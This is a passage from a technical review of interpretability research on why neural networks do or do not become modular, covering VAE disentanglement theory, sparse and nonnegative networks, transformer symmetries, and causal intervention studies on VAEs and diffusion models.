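Rotating the latents by 45 degrees changes the coefficients from 50 and 3 to 30.5 and 22.5, and raises the lowest possible error to 52.4. Both latents now matter to the output, so neither is a good place for the noise. The best rotation gives an error of 23.2, and with it the two latents change the pixels in directions at right angles to each other.

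Rolínek and colleagues proved a similar result for nonlinear decoders. They held the rest of the loss fixed and minimised the error that the noise causes. At every minimum, small changes in different latents move the output in perpendicular directions. For a linear decoder, this amounts to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The proof assumes that every latent is either precise or ignored by the decoder. In their experiments, the simplified KL term that follows from this assumption was within 3 per cent of the true one for at least 90 per cent of training.

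They also tested the diagonal restriction by removing it. The table shows results for dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes with known factors such as size and position. A β-VAE multiplies the KL term of a VAE by a constant β, here 4. The distance is zero when the latents' effects are at right angles, and the disentanglement score runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Distance from right angles | Disentanglement score |
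|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal posterior | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| VAE, diagonal posterior | 1.08 | 0.21 |
| β-VAE, correlations allowed | 1.73 | 0.12 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 1.62 | 0.09 |
| Random decoder | 1.86 | not given |

Allowing correlations removed most of the alignment, even though the model still had an ELBO objective with the same β. This is good evidence that the restriction causes the alignment. However, even the best model scored only 0.33, which is far from complete separation.

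### The size of the penalty

Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces*, gives a formula for the cost of the diagonal restriction. Let P be the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, that the posterior would have without the restriction. For a decoder that is roughly linear near the point in question, P = I + G/τ². The identity matrix I comes from the prior, G describes how strongly each latent changes the output and how far these changes overlap, and τ is the scale of the output noise. The penalty is

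Δ = ½ (Σₐ log Pₐₐ − log det P),

where the sum runs over the diagonal entries. It is zero if P is diagonal and positive otherwise.

For example, let the precision matrix P have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The two latents change the output in the same way, so the decoder responds only to their sum. The diagonal entries are both 2 and the determinant is 3, so the penalty is ½(log 2 + log 2 − log 3) = 0.144 nats. A rotation by 45 degrees gives one latent that carries the sum and another that has no effect on the output. P becomes diagonal, with entries 3 and 1, and the penalty falls to ½(log 3 + log 1 − log 3) = 0. Training can therefore reduce the loss by 0.144 nats per data point by giving the sum its own latent.

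The gain depends on the factors having unequal effects. With precisions of 3 and 2.9, a 45-degree rotation raises the penalty by only 0.00014 nats, about a thousandth as much. With equal precisions, rotation does not change the penalty at all. The horizontal and vertical positions of a round spot have equal precisions, since moving the spot a little in either direction changes the image by the same amount. The penalty therefore does not favour a VAE that stores these positions in separate latents.

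Kalinin also warns that alignment with the axes is not the same as separating meaningful factors. Training can favour storing a class label along an axis that already carries some continuous property over using another axis. The latents' effects can then be at right angles even though one latent mixes two factors.

### An exact condition

Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, replaces the approximate link between posterior and decoder with an exact one. Among all normal distributions, the one that maximises the ELBO for an input x has a covariance matrix Σₓ that satisfies

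Σₓ⁻¹ = I + (1/βσ²) E[JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH].

Here d(z) is the decoder's output, J and H contain its first and second derivatives, σ² is the output noise variance, and E averages over posterior samples of z. A diagonal encoder can match this distribution only if the right-hand side is also diagonal. Otherwise the ELBO is lower than it could be, so training tends to make the decoder's derivatives diagonal.

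Allen defines disentanglement as a split of the output's probability density into independent parts, one for each latent. For smooth decoders, Allen proved that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

- Different latents change the output in directions at right angles.
- The strength of each latent's effect depends only on that latent's own value.

Real images can easily violate the condition on strength. For instance, changing the size of a square on a black background alters the pixels more if the square is bright than if it is dim.

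The identity constrains only the sum of two terms, averaged over the posterior, so the average can be diagonal even if the decoder does not meet the conditions at each point. Allen suggests that this is why VAEs disentangle inconsistently. The averaging may also explain why a larger β helps, since it widens the posteriors and training then applies the pressure over more of the latent space.

### Why disentanglement needs further assumptions

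Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a limit on learning separate factors from unlabelled data. For any two or more independent latent variables z with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one functions f give f(z) the same distribution as z, yet a change in any entry of z changes every entry of f(z). If z₁ and z₂ are standard normal variables, one such function returns (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. For other distributions, one can convert each variable to a normal one, rotate, and convert back.

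A model with latents f(z) and a decoder that undoes the mixing by f generates the same images as the original model, with the same probabilities. A method that uses only the images therefore cannot distinguish the two models, and the latents it finds will be mixed relative to the factors of at least one of them.

Locatello and colleagues take the theorem to mean that disentanglement requires assumptions about both the model and the data, not that it is impossible in practice. A diagonal posterior is one assumption about the model. Allen argues that it rules out the arbitrary rotations that impossibility proofs rely on, and so lets VAEs approximately identify independent components without labels.

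The data must still fit the assumption. Suppose two independent standard normal factors s₁ and s₂ produce two pixels with the values s₁ + s₂ and s₂. The factors' effects on the pixels are not at right angles. A linear VAE with a diagonal posterior would align its latents with the principal components of the pixels, and one latent would be about 0.53s₁ + 0.85s₂. This is disentangled by Allen's definition because the latents are independent components of the data, but neither latent is one of the factors that produced the data.

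Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six variants of the VAE. Random seeds and settings such as β appeared to matter more than the choice of variant. Knowing that a model is a VAE is therefore little help in predicting how modular its latents will be.

The diagonal-posterior argument also does not extend to every model trained on an ELBO. It does not apply to diffusion models for images and text, because they have no learned encoder and their hidden layers are ordinary network activations.

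### Nonnegative neurons and the range of the factors

Ordinary hidden neurons can also become modular because of constraints on their activity. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) studied linear networks in which activity cannot be negative and high activity is penalised. They proved that if the factors are independent, the representation with the lowest penalty uses separate neurons for separate factors. In a later correction, they added assumptions needed for the version of the result that recovers factors from mixed data. One is that the neurons' activity is a linear function of the factors.

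Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found the exact condition under which linear autoencoders become modular, and showed that the encoded factors need not be independent. In their model, neurons z = Ws + b encode the factors s, a linear readout recovers s perfectly, and no neuron's activity may fall below zero. Training minimises the average squared activity plus a penalty on the squared weights. In ordinary machine learning, the closest equivalents to the limit on activity and the weight penalty are the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights.

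Consider two uncorrelated factors that each range from −1 to 1 with an average of zero. A mixed neuron has the activity s₁ + s₂ + b, while separate neurons have the activities s₁ + b₁ and s₂ + b₂. The average squared activity is the variance plus the square of the bias. The variances add up to the same total either way, so only the biases matter:

- If every combination of values occurs, s₁ + s₂ can be as low as −2. The mixed neuron needs a bias of 2, which costs 2² = 4. The separate neurons need a bias of 1 each, which costs 1² + 1² = 2, so separate neurons win.
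- If the corners of the square are missing, so that s₁ + s₂ never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1.2. This costs 1.44, while the separate neurons still cost 2, so mixing wins.

One mixed neuron cannot convey both factors, but two can. If all four corners are missing in the same way, neurons based on (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 recover both factors, and the total penalty for their biases is also 1.44.

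For the general case, Dorrell and colleagues draw an ellipse whose shape depends on each factor's minimum and on the correlations between factors. The best representation is modular if and only if the ellipse lies inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every data point. In the example, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The full square contains the circle, but the line s₁ + s₂ = −1.2 cuts it because the line passes 0.85 from the centre. A mixed representation becomes better once the sum never falls below −√2, or about −1.41.

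A few extreme data points can therefore matter more than the overall statistics. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing one point changed the best representation from modular to mixed. Separate neurons can still represent correlated factors if the data include every combination of the factors' extreme values.

Nonlinear networks followed the same pattern. In one task, a network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. When the network's activity was constrained to be nonnegative and its activity and weights were penalised, separate neurons handled the two answers. Removing extreme combinations of the answers from the training data made individual neurons respond to both, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Without the nonnegativity constraint and the penalties, the network did not become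 modular.

Recurrent networks that had to produce two waves also fit the theory. The network mixed cos t and cos 2t in the same neurons. These two waves never reach their minimum together, because cos 2t is 1 whenever cos t is −1. When the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, the waves came arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and the network used separate neurons for each wave.

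### Noise and competition between neurons

The effect of noise depends on how it varies with activity. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks to apply four unrelated functions to four separate inputs. They added noise to each neuron with a variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the neuron's activity. With one hidden layer, the noise raises the expected squared error by

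σ² Σ W² |h|^α,

where the sum runs over the hidden neurons' outgoing weights W and σ² sets the strength of the noise.

If α = 0, the noise does not depend on activity, and the extra error is an ordinary penalty on squared weights. Rotating the hidden neurons does not change this penalty, and the trained networks stayed mixed. With α = 1 or α = 2, nonlinear networks developed four separate pathways, but a linear network stayed mixed even with α = 2.

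Stronger noise made the networks more modular but less accurate. The amount of training data needed for modularity grew exponentially with the number of separate parts in the task. Qian and colleagues could replace the noise with a penalty on the product of activity and squared outgoing weights, but the networks still needed enough data.

Making groups of neurons compete is another way to separate them. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) divided hidden layers of an image classifier into groups and let only the most active group respond to each image. An extra loss term rewarded a clear choice of group for each image and balanced use of the groups overall. On 100 image classes, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs, shared a group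 about three times as often as expected by chance.

Modular connections were not enough to produce this specialisation. A penalty grouped the weights into weakly connected clusters, but the clusters did not take on distinct roles. Groups did specialise when all of them stayed active during training, but they then could not work without each other.

### Latent prediction

Latent prediction does not determine the axes of the representation. For an encoder f and a predictor p, the error is p(f(context)) − f(target). If we multiply every representation by an invertible matrix A, and change the predictor to apply A⁻¹ to its input and A to its output, the new error is A times the old one. *Social-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an error of zero therefore stays zero for every invertible A.

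In practice the error is not zero, and some choices of A change the loss. For instance, halving every representation cuts the squared error to a quarter. But rotations do not change the length of the error, so they preserve the loss at any error level. A representation with one factor per coordinate therefore has the same loss as a rotated version that spreads every factor over all coordinates.

Zhang and colleagues trained models separately on different views of the same scenes and found that a single linear map could approximately translate one model's representations into another's. The models had evidently learned much the same information, but the loss did not require them to store it in the same coordinates. Comparing the models coordinate by coordinate could therefore make them look less alike than they are.

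### Next-token prediction and attention heads

The next-token loss depends only on the network's output probabilities, and the rotation of the residual stream that Elhage and colleagues described leaves these unchanged. The loss therefore sets no preferred axes for the stream. MLP neurons allow fewer such changes because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. One can generally reorder the neurons, and with some functions rescale them, without changing the output, but mixing them generally changes it.

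Attention heads combine both kinds of behaviour. Within a head, multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the attention scores unchanged. Values and outputs allow a similar change. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* notes that some position encodings restrict this freedom. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that, under conditions that weights normally meet, the only freedom between heads is their order.

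*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives an example with two heads of four coordinates each. Of the 40,320 ways to reorder the eight coordinates, only 1,152 keep each head's coordinates together. The rest mix coordinates between heads and generally change the output. The division into heads is therefore part of the architecture, whatever the training objective.

The architecture does not determine how many heads share a task. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that one head can be split into two with the same attention pattern, whose outputs add up to that of the original head. One induction head therefore gives the same next-token loss as two copies at half strength. Weight decay would slightly favour the single head, since the copy needs its own query and key matrices. It is therefore unsurprising that Li and Subramani found circuits made of heads and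 MLP blocks to be hardly specific to their tasks.

The same reasoning applies to masked diffusion transformers, because their loss also depends only on output probabilities. It gives no reason to expect them to be more distributed than next-token models. If components become less specialised after conversion to diffusion, as Kong and colleagues report, the cause must be what the new task requires or how training proceeds.

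### Sparse weights in transformers

Restricting a transformer's weights can make it more modular without changing its training objective. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict the next token of Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

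Keeping most weights at zero removes the freedom to rotate the residual stream, because a rotation would generally turn a matrix of mostly zeros into one with few zeros. Each neuron can also read from or write to only a few coordinates of the stream, so spreading a concept over many coordinates uses up scarce connections.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of sparse weights on circuit size by writing 20 simple tasks and searching for the smallest circuit that could perform each one. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same next-token loss. Replacing everything outside a circuit with average activations preserved task performance, while removing the circuit severely damaged it. The models also had mildly sparse activations, with about one in four nonzero, so sparse weights may not explain the whole difference.

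One circuit uses only nine connections to close a string with the matching quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, and copies that value to the end of the string.

Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes, which suggests that they may use a similar method, even if they spread it over more components.

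Whittington and colleagues found that sparsity constraints did not separate factors in their small linear networks, where separation required nonnegative activity. They tested whether each neuron responds to a single factor, whereas Gao and colleagues measured the size of a task's circuit. Some neurons in Gao and colleagues' circuits still served several tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights in sparse models each have an identifiable role, unlike weights in dense models.

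### Assumptions that fail in large models

The diagonal-posterior argument requires a small set of latents whose noise the network learns to adjust, which an ordinary language model doesn't have. Even in a VAE, the argument covers only the latents between the encoder and decoder, so the layers within those two networks could be distributed.

Dorrell and colleagues' theorem requires nonnegative activity, but the residual stream contains negative values, and many transformers use MLP activation functions that also allow them. The theorem also requires a penalty on activity, whereas large models usually have only weight decay, which does not separate factors in this theory. Finally, it assumes that there are more neurons than factors and that every factor is recovered perfectly. Superposition, in which features share neurons, violates both assumptions. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed imperfect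 recovery, very rare data points lost their influence, although they count fully in the exact theorem.

Natural language also lacks a short list of factors that combine freely. Many combinations of topic, grammar and style never occur, so the data often lack the most extreme combinations. If the data requirement that Qian and colleagues found held for language, a model would also need impossibly many examples to separate hundreds of factors.

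Weight sparsity has been tested in real language models, but only small ones. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. They also found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

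## Intervention experiments on variational autoencoders

A VAE's diagonal posterior encourages its latents to line up with separate factors, but the theory covers only the latents. Experiments that change activations inside trained VAEs can test how strong this tendency is and whether the surrounding layers share it. Most of the evidence from such experiments comes from one research group.

### Six kinds of VAE and four interventions

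Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, trained six kinds of VAE on five image datasets with three random seeds each, or 90 models in all. An earlier version of the study covered three kinds of VAE and two datasets. The continuous models had ten latents, an encoder with three convolutional layers and a decoder that mirrors it. One was a standard VAE. The other five kinds change the loss or the latents:

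- The β-VAE multiplies the KL term by 4.
- FactorVAE adds a penalty on statistical dependence between latents, which a second network estimates.
- β-TC-VAE splits the KL term into three parts, so that each can have its own weight.
- DIP-VAE-II penalises correlations between latents across the dataset.
- VQ-VAE replaces continuous latents with vectors from a learned codebook of 512 entries.

The researchers intervened on the trained models at four points:

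1. They changed one factor of the input image, such as an object's colour, and recorded how activations changed throughout the encoder.
2. They encoded an image, swept one latent from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and recorded how the decoded image changed.
3. They patched individual neurons with their activations on another image.
4. They gave one component the activations it has on an altered image, left everything else alone, and calculated how much of the alteration's total effect this reproduced. This is called causal mediation analysis.

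The second intervention yields causal effect strength (CES),

CES(i) = E‖D(z) − D(z̃ᵢ)‖,

where D is the decoder, z is an image's encoding and z̃ᵢ is the same encoding with latent i changed. It measures how far the pixels move, whatever factor the latent represents. The first intervention yields circuit modularity,

M = 1 − average of ρ(Δaᵢ, Δaⱼ).

Here Δaᵢ lists how much each neuron in a layer changes when factor i changes, ρ is the Pearson correlation, and the average covers all pairs of factors. Modularity is near 0 if every factor produces the same pattern of changes, and near 1 if the patterns are unrelated.

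Roy and colleagues compared these measures with DCI, an established score that requires no intervention. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, set out the calculation. A probe learns to predict the true factors from the latents, which gives each latent an importance for each factor. If P_ik is the share of latent i's importance that belongs to factor k, and there are K factors, the latent's score is

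D_i = 1 + Σ P_ik log_K P_ik,

summed over the factors. A latent that matters for only one factor scores 1, and one that matters equally for all of them scores 0. With six factors, a latent divided equally between two scores 0.61. The model's score is an average of these, weighted by each latent's importance.

A high DCI score requires factors to align with individual latent axes. Eastwood and colleagues point out that latents that mix all the factors linearly can score 0 even though a linear probe recovers every factor perfectly. The score can also be too low when the factors are mostly separated. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) gives an example in which each latent reflects one factor well and the others equally poorly, yet the score is only 0.6. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) notes that this part of DCI is also known as modularity, but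 below, "modularity" means the correlation measure unless stated otherwise.

### Results on 3DShapes

The 3DShapes dataset contains computer-generated images of an object in a room. Six factors vary independently: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. The table gives averages over the seeds, with modularity measured at the latent layer.

| Model | DCI | Modularity | Causal effect strength |
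|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 0.669 | 0.464 | 22.8 |
| β-VAE | 0.805 | 0.220 | 18.8 |
| FactorVAE | 0.749 | 0.160 | 21.3 |
| β-TC-VAE | 0.681 | 0.392 | 22.9 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.867 | 0.802 | 19.5 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.424 | 0.005 | 9.4 |

The β-VAE has a higher DCI than the standard VAE but half the modularity. DIP-VAE-II scores highest on both, so the two measures do not always conflict. Its DCI comes from only two seeds because the calculation failed on the third.

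The β-TC-VAE results help estimate the noise in the modularity scores. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) showed that the KL term splits into three parts that sum to the original. Roy and colleagues gave each part a weight of one, so their β-TC-VAE has the same loss as the standard VAE and is in effect a repeat measurement. Its modularity of 0.392 differs from the standard VAE's by 0.07. Roy and colleagues do not report the variation between seeds, but the standard VAE's first seed is listed at 0.575 in a separate experiment, so the other two averaged about 0.41. The gap of 0.24 between the standard VAE and the β-VAE is larger than these differences, so it is probably real, though three seeds are few.

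Roy and colleagues treat the two models as different architectures throughout. They call β-TC-VAE the best model on SmallNORB, a set of greyscale photographs of objects, although the standard VAE has the same DCI of 0.268.

On three of the other datasets, the β-VAE was less modular than the standard VAE, but it was more modular on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces. On SmallNORB and MPI3D, another set of object images, no model's modularity exceeded 0.04. The data therefore matter at least as much as the type of VAE. The β-VAE's DCI was three times the standard VAE's on dSprites, but lower on CelebA and SmallNORB. Roy and colleagues suggest that a strong KL penalty leaves too few usable latents when a dataset has nearly as many factors as the model has latents. This could explain the result on CelebA, for which they used ten attributes, but SmallNORB has only five factors,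 the same number as dSprites.

The paper presents a trade-off between causal effect strength and DCI as its main finding. Across models, the correlation between the two was −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on 3DShapes, but on CelebA and SmallNORB it was positive and not statistically significant. Each correlation is based on at most five models, two of which have the same loss.

### Why the measures disagree

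DCI depends on which latents a probe uses to predict a factor, whereas modularity depends on how far all the latents move when that factor changes. The table shows made-up responses of four latents in two models.

| Model | Response to a change of colour | Response to a change of size | Correlation | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0, 3 | 0, 1, 0, 3 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| B | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 1, 3 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

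In model A, a probe could predict colour from the first latent alone and size from the second alone, which would give a perfect DCI of 1. Its modularity is still low, because the fourth latent responds strongly to changes in both colour and size. In model B, every latent responds to both factors. If the probe's importances are proportional to these responses, DCI is only 0.09, even though modularity is perfect.

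DIP-VAE-II resembles model B on CelebA, with a modularity of 0.676 and a DCI of 0.073. Roy and colleagues suggest that it forms separate circuits that each encode a mixture of correlated facial attributes. The β-VAE may resemble model A. Its modularity on dSprites is 0.001, so changing an object's shape moves the latents in almost exactly the same proportions as changing its position. This is hard to reconcile with a DCI three times the standard VAE's, unless a few latents that respond to any change dominate the correlations. Roy and colleagues do not test this explanation.

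Another intervention-based measure does not support the conclusion that DCI is misleading because it only measures correlation, and that interventions reveal the true structure. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) changed one latent, decoded the result into an image and encoded that image again to see which latents responded. By limiting the changes to values that differ in a single true factor, they measured how strongly each latent responds to each factor. Their causal disentanglement score is the share of all responses that belong to each latent's main factor, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

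They trained VAEs with 12 latents on 3DShapes and raised β from 1 to 8. The causal score rose from 0.44 to 0.71, and DCI from 0.30 to 0.66. Models with 24 latents followed the same pattern. A third measure, from *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018), also rose, from 0.44 to 0.63 in the 12-latent models. The conflict on 3DShapes therefore probably comes from how Roy and colleagues calculate modularity, and a stronger KL penalty does seem to make individual latents more specific to one factor.

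DCI can still reflect correlation rather than causation. In one of Leeb and colleagues' models, it linked latent 4 to the object's size, but interventions showed that latent 20 mainly controlled size. Changing latent 20 also changed latent 4, but not vice versa.

In language models too, a feature can be a specific indicator of one concept without controlling only that concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, examined sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The features scored well on DCI's disentanglement measure for concepts such as tense and sentiment, but amplifying the feature most correlated with one concept often affected others. With the most common type of autoencoder, the effect on the intended concept was on average only about 0.3 times the combined effect on the other concepts.

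Even two measures from the same group can disagree widely. Roy and colleagues found that 27 to 59 per cent of units responded to a single factor in their preliminary study, but 100 per cent did in their larger one, across every model and dataset. They attribute the difference to measuring each unit's effect on the output instead of its activation. However, the larger study's results cannot help to compare the standard VAE with DIP-VAE-II, because both score 100 per cent.

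### Modularity outside the latent layer

On 3DShapes, nearly all the modularity was at the latent layer. The convolutional layers scored close to zero in every model, except for one decoder layer that reached 0.08 to 0.16 in several models. Roy and colleagues conclude that factor-specific processing emerges at the bottleneck, where ten numbers have to describe the whole image. That fits the theory, but a convolutional layer has thousands of activations, and many may respond to almost any change in the image. As in model A, these could hide smaller groups of specialised neurons.

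Roy and colleagues' mediation results are harder to accept as evidence of where the factors are encoded. For shape in the β-VAE trained on dSprites, the first two encoder layers scored 0.139 and 0.120, while the third scored 0.001. Scores for the other factors were almost the same. They infer that the early layers encode the factors and the third only refines the result. However, no connection bypasses the third layer, so all the information that reaches the latents must pass through it. The drop more likely comes from how they calculated mediation, perhaps because they replaced parts of a layer instead of the whole layer.

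An older experiment did find specialised groups of channels in a decoder's convolutional layers. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, trained a β-VAE on CelebA and used a form of activation patching:

1. Generate two faces from random latents and store a channel's activations for the second face.
2. Generate the first face again with the stored activations in that channel, and record which pixels change.
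3. Repeat this for many pairs of faces and for every channel, then group the channels that affect similar parts of the image.
4. Patch a whole group at once.

The channels formed three groups, one mainly affecting the background, one the face and one the hair. When the researchers transferred the face group, the second person's facial features appeared in the first image while the hair stayed the same. When they clustered different subsets of the data into three groups, more than 90 per cent of channels were assigned consistently, but consistency fell considerably with four groups. Some channels affected more than one region.

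Both results can be true. Besserve and colleagues grouped channels by which part of the image they affect, and background, face and hair occupy different parts. In 3DShapes, an object's size, shape and orientation all affect the same pixels. A decoder could therefore separate regions of an image without separating factors that affect the same region.

Besserve and colleagues obtained similar groups from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The GAN's architecture resembled the β-VAE's, but its training objective contains no ELBO. The groups evidently do not depend on the VAE objective, and training convolutional layers on aligned photographs of faces may be enough to produce them.

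The GAN experiment and Leeb and colleagues' scores are independent of Roy and colleagues' work, but not of each other, because Michel Besserve and Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen co-wrote both papers. Nobody appears to have repeated the modularity measurements.

### Discrete latents in the VQ-VAE

The VQ-VAE had by far the lowest causal effect strength on every dataset. On dSprites its effect strength was 0.17, compared with 8.2 for the standard VAE, and only one of its ten latent dimensions had a noticeable effect. Yet it reconstructed images better than any other model, so its decoder must depend heavily on the latents.

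The sweep fails because a VQ-VAE replaces each latent vector with the nearest entry in its codebook before decoding. Changing one number alters the decoder's input, and so the image, only if a different entry becomes the nearest. VQ-VAEs also usually divide an image into a grid and store a separate code for each cell, which would further limit the effect of changing a single number. Roy and colleagues report that the few pixels that did change were in very small regions.

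Their abstract describes the effects as near zero, but on 3DShapes the figure was 9.4, about 40 per cent of the standard VAE's. The sweep can therefore select new codebook entries on some datasets. Roy and colleagues propose replacing one entry with another directly, which would test the units that the decoder uses. Until someone does this, the low scores are not evidence for or against modularity in discrete latents.

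### VAEs trained on tables

Most VAE research uses images, but people also use VAEs to fill gaps in tables and detect unusual records. In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained the five continuous types on four tables, covering personal income, credit defaults, bank marketing and wine quality, and on dSprites for comparison. They trained each type on each dataset with three seeds, giving 75 models, all with fully connected layers instead of convolutions.

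The abstract reports about 50 per cent lower modularity in the models trained on tables than in those trained on images. The averages in the paper differ by only about a quarter, at 0.092 for tables and 0.125 for images. Only the standard VAE and FactorVAE show a gap of roughly half. Modularity is 0.167 for images and 0.087 for tables in the standard VAE, and 0.126 and 0.066 in FactorVAE. In the β-VAE, modularity is higher for tables (0.132) than for images (0.087).

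These figures are not comparable with those for 3DShapes, because the second study defines modularity differently. It groups the input features by meaning, such as education or employment, and measures how evenly each latent responds to the groups. This resembles DCI more than the earlier correlation measure. When the researchers assigned features to groups at random as a control, average modularity fell only from 0.099 to 0.080, so most of the score does not depend on the meaning of the groups.

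Roy and colleagues attribute the lower modularity to the data. Age, education and occupation are correlated in real populations, while the factors in dSprites are independent by design. The explanation is reasonable and agrees with the theoretical results on correlated factors, but one synthetic image dataset is a narrow basis for comparing image and tabular data. The first study's results also varied greatly from one image dataset to another.

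The β-VAE's high modularity on tabular data shows another weakness of the measure. On the income data, sweeping the β-VAE's latents changed the output by only 0.0003 on average, compared with 0.078 for the standard VAE, and its reconstruction error was twice as high. The model had almost stopped using its latents. Modularity depends only on how the encoder responds and weights every latent equally, so latents that hardly affect the output can still raise the score.

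The second study also revises the measure of causal effect strength. The original version sweeps every latent from −3 to 3, which pushes a latent that varies little far beyond its usual range. If the decoder is roughly linear, the change in the output is proportional to the width of the sweep, so the fixed range overstates the influence of a latent with standard deviation σ by a factor of 1/σ. The new version sweeps three standard deviations to either side of the latent's average, where σ is the larger of the spread of the encoder's means across the dataset and the typical width of the posterior.

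Roy and colleagues illustrate the correction with σ = 0.1, for which the old method exaggerates the effect tenfold. This is a worked example and not a measured error, and such a small σ should be rare in a fully trained VAE. For a latent with posterior mean μ and posterior standard deviation s, the KL term is

½(μ² + s² − log s² − 1).

The encoder can rescale a latent without affecting the reconstruction if the decoder reverses the change. The average KL term is lowest at the scale where the averages of μ² and s² add up to one. At least one of these averages must then be at least a half, so σ should be at least about 0.7. The old method would therefore exaggerate the effect by a factor of roughly 1.4 at most. This estimate assumes that the means centre on zero and that s does not vary much between inputs.

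### VAE circuits and transformer circuits

In the second study, Roy and colleagues define a VAE circuit as a set of latents and the encoder pathways into them that together carry information from a group of input features to the decoder's output. They define the circuit's strength as its causal effect strength. This definition covers where information travels but not how the network transforms it.

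The induction circuit describes a procedure of tagging, matching and copying, from which researchers can predict which positions each head will attend to and what will happen when they disable it. By contrast, Roy and colleagues found a latent in a β-VAE that represents the orientation of objects in 3DShapes. Sweeping this latent shows that the decoder uses it to set orientation, but not how the encoder computes orientation from pixels. Of the four levels at which a finding can carry over, VAE studies mostly provide evidence about features, using interventions to show that the features affect the output, and do not identify an algorithm that researchers could look for in another network.

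According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, evidence for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. The VAE studies fall short of this standard. Roy and colleagues patched individual neurons, but they had no summary measure for the results, and leaving out the patching changed none of their four main metrics. They also did not build a simpler circuit to replace a learned one.

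The VAE paper contrasts the "discrete and compositional" circuits of transformers with the "distributed and continuous" circuits of VAEs, and suggests that they may differ because VAEs reconstruct continuous data. Part of its evidence is that causal effect strength is spread over many latents in the standard VAE and DIP-VAE-II. However, the effect would also be spread evenly in a highly modular network with ten latents that each controlled a different factor. The description of transformers is also too simple, since Li and Subramani found that circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are hardly specific to their tasks. The research on transformers and the research on VAEs also differ in architecture, data and method, so the contrast cannot be attributed to the training objective.

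Both cases can be called circuits in the loose sense of a set of components that matter for something, but the VAE examples are incomplete under the stricter definition of a subset of components that carries out an identifiable computation. Nothing about VAEs prevents researchers from completing these examples. Their encoders are often small convolutional networks, and Olah and colleagues explained curve detectors in a much larger convolutional network by reading the weights between layers. Doing the same for the orientation latent would produce a circuit that researchers could compare step by step with those in other networks.

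## Experiments on image diffusion models and video predictors

A text-to-image model usually combines three networks. A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token. A denoising network uses these vectors to turn noise into a compressed picture over many steps, and a VAE decodes the result into pixels. The text enters the denoising network through cross-attention, in which image positions supply the queries and text tokens supply the keys and values. For denoising, early models use a UNet, a mainly convolutional network that shrinks the image and then enlarges it again. Many newer models use a transformer.

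### Causal tracing in text-to-image models

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted the patching method that Meng and colleagues had used for factual recall. They gave Stable Diffusion prompts such as "A bicycle in the style of Van Gogh" and added noise to the vector for the artist's name, so that the image no longer matched the prompt. They then restored the original activations of one layer at a time, at every denoising step. A layer counted as causal if restoring it brought back the style, which they measured with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a caption. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP's text encoder to process its prompts.

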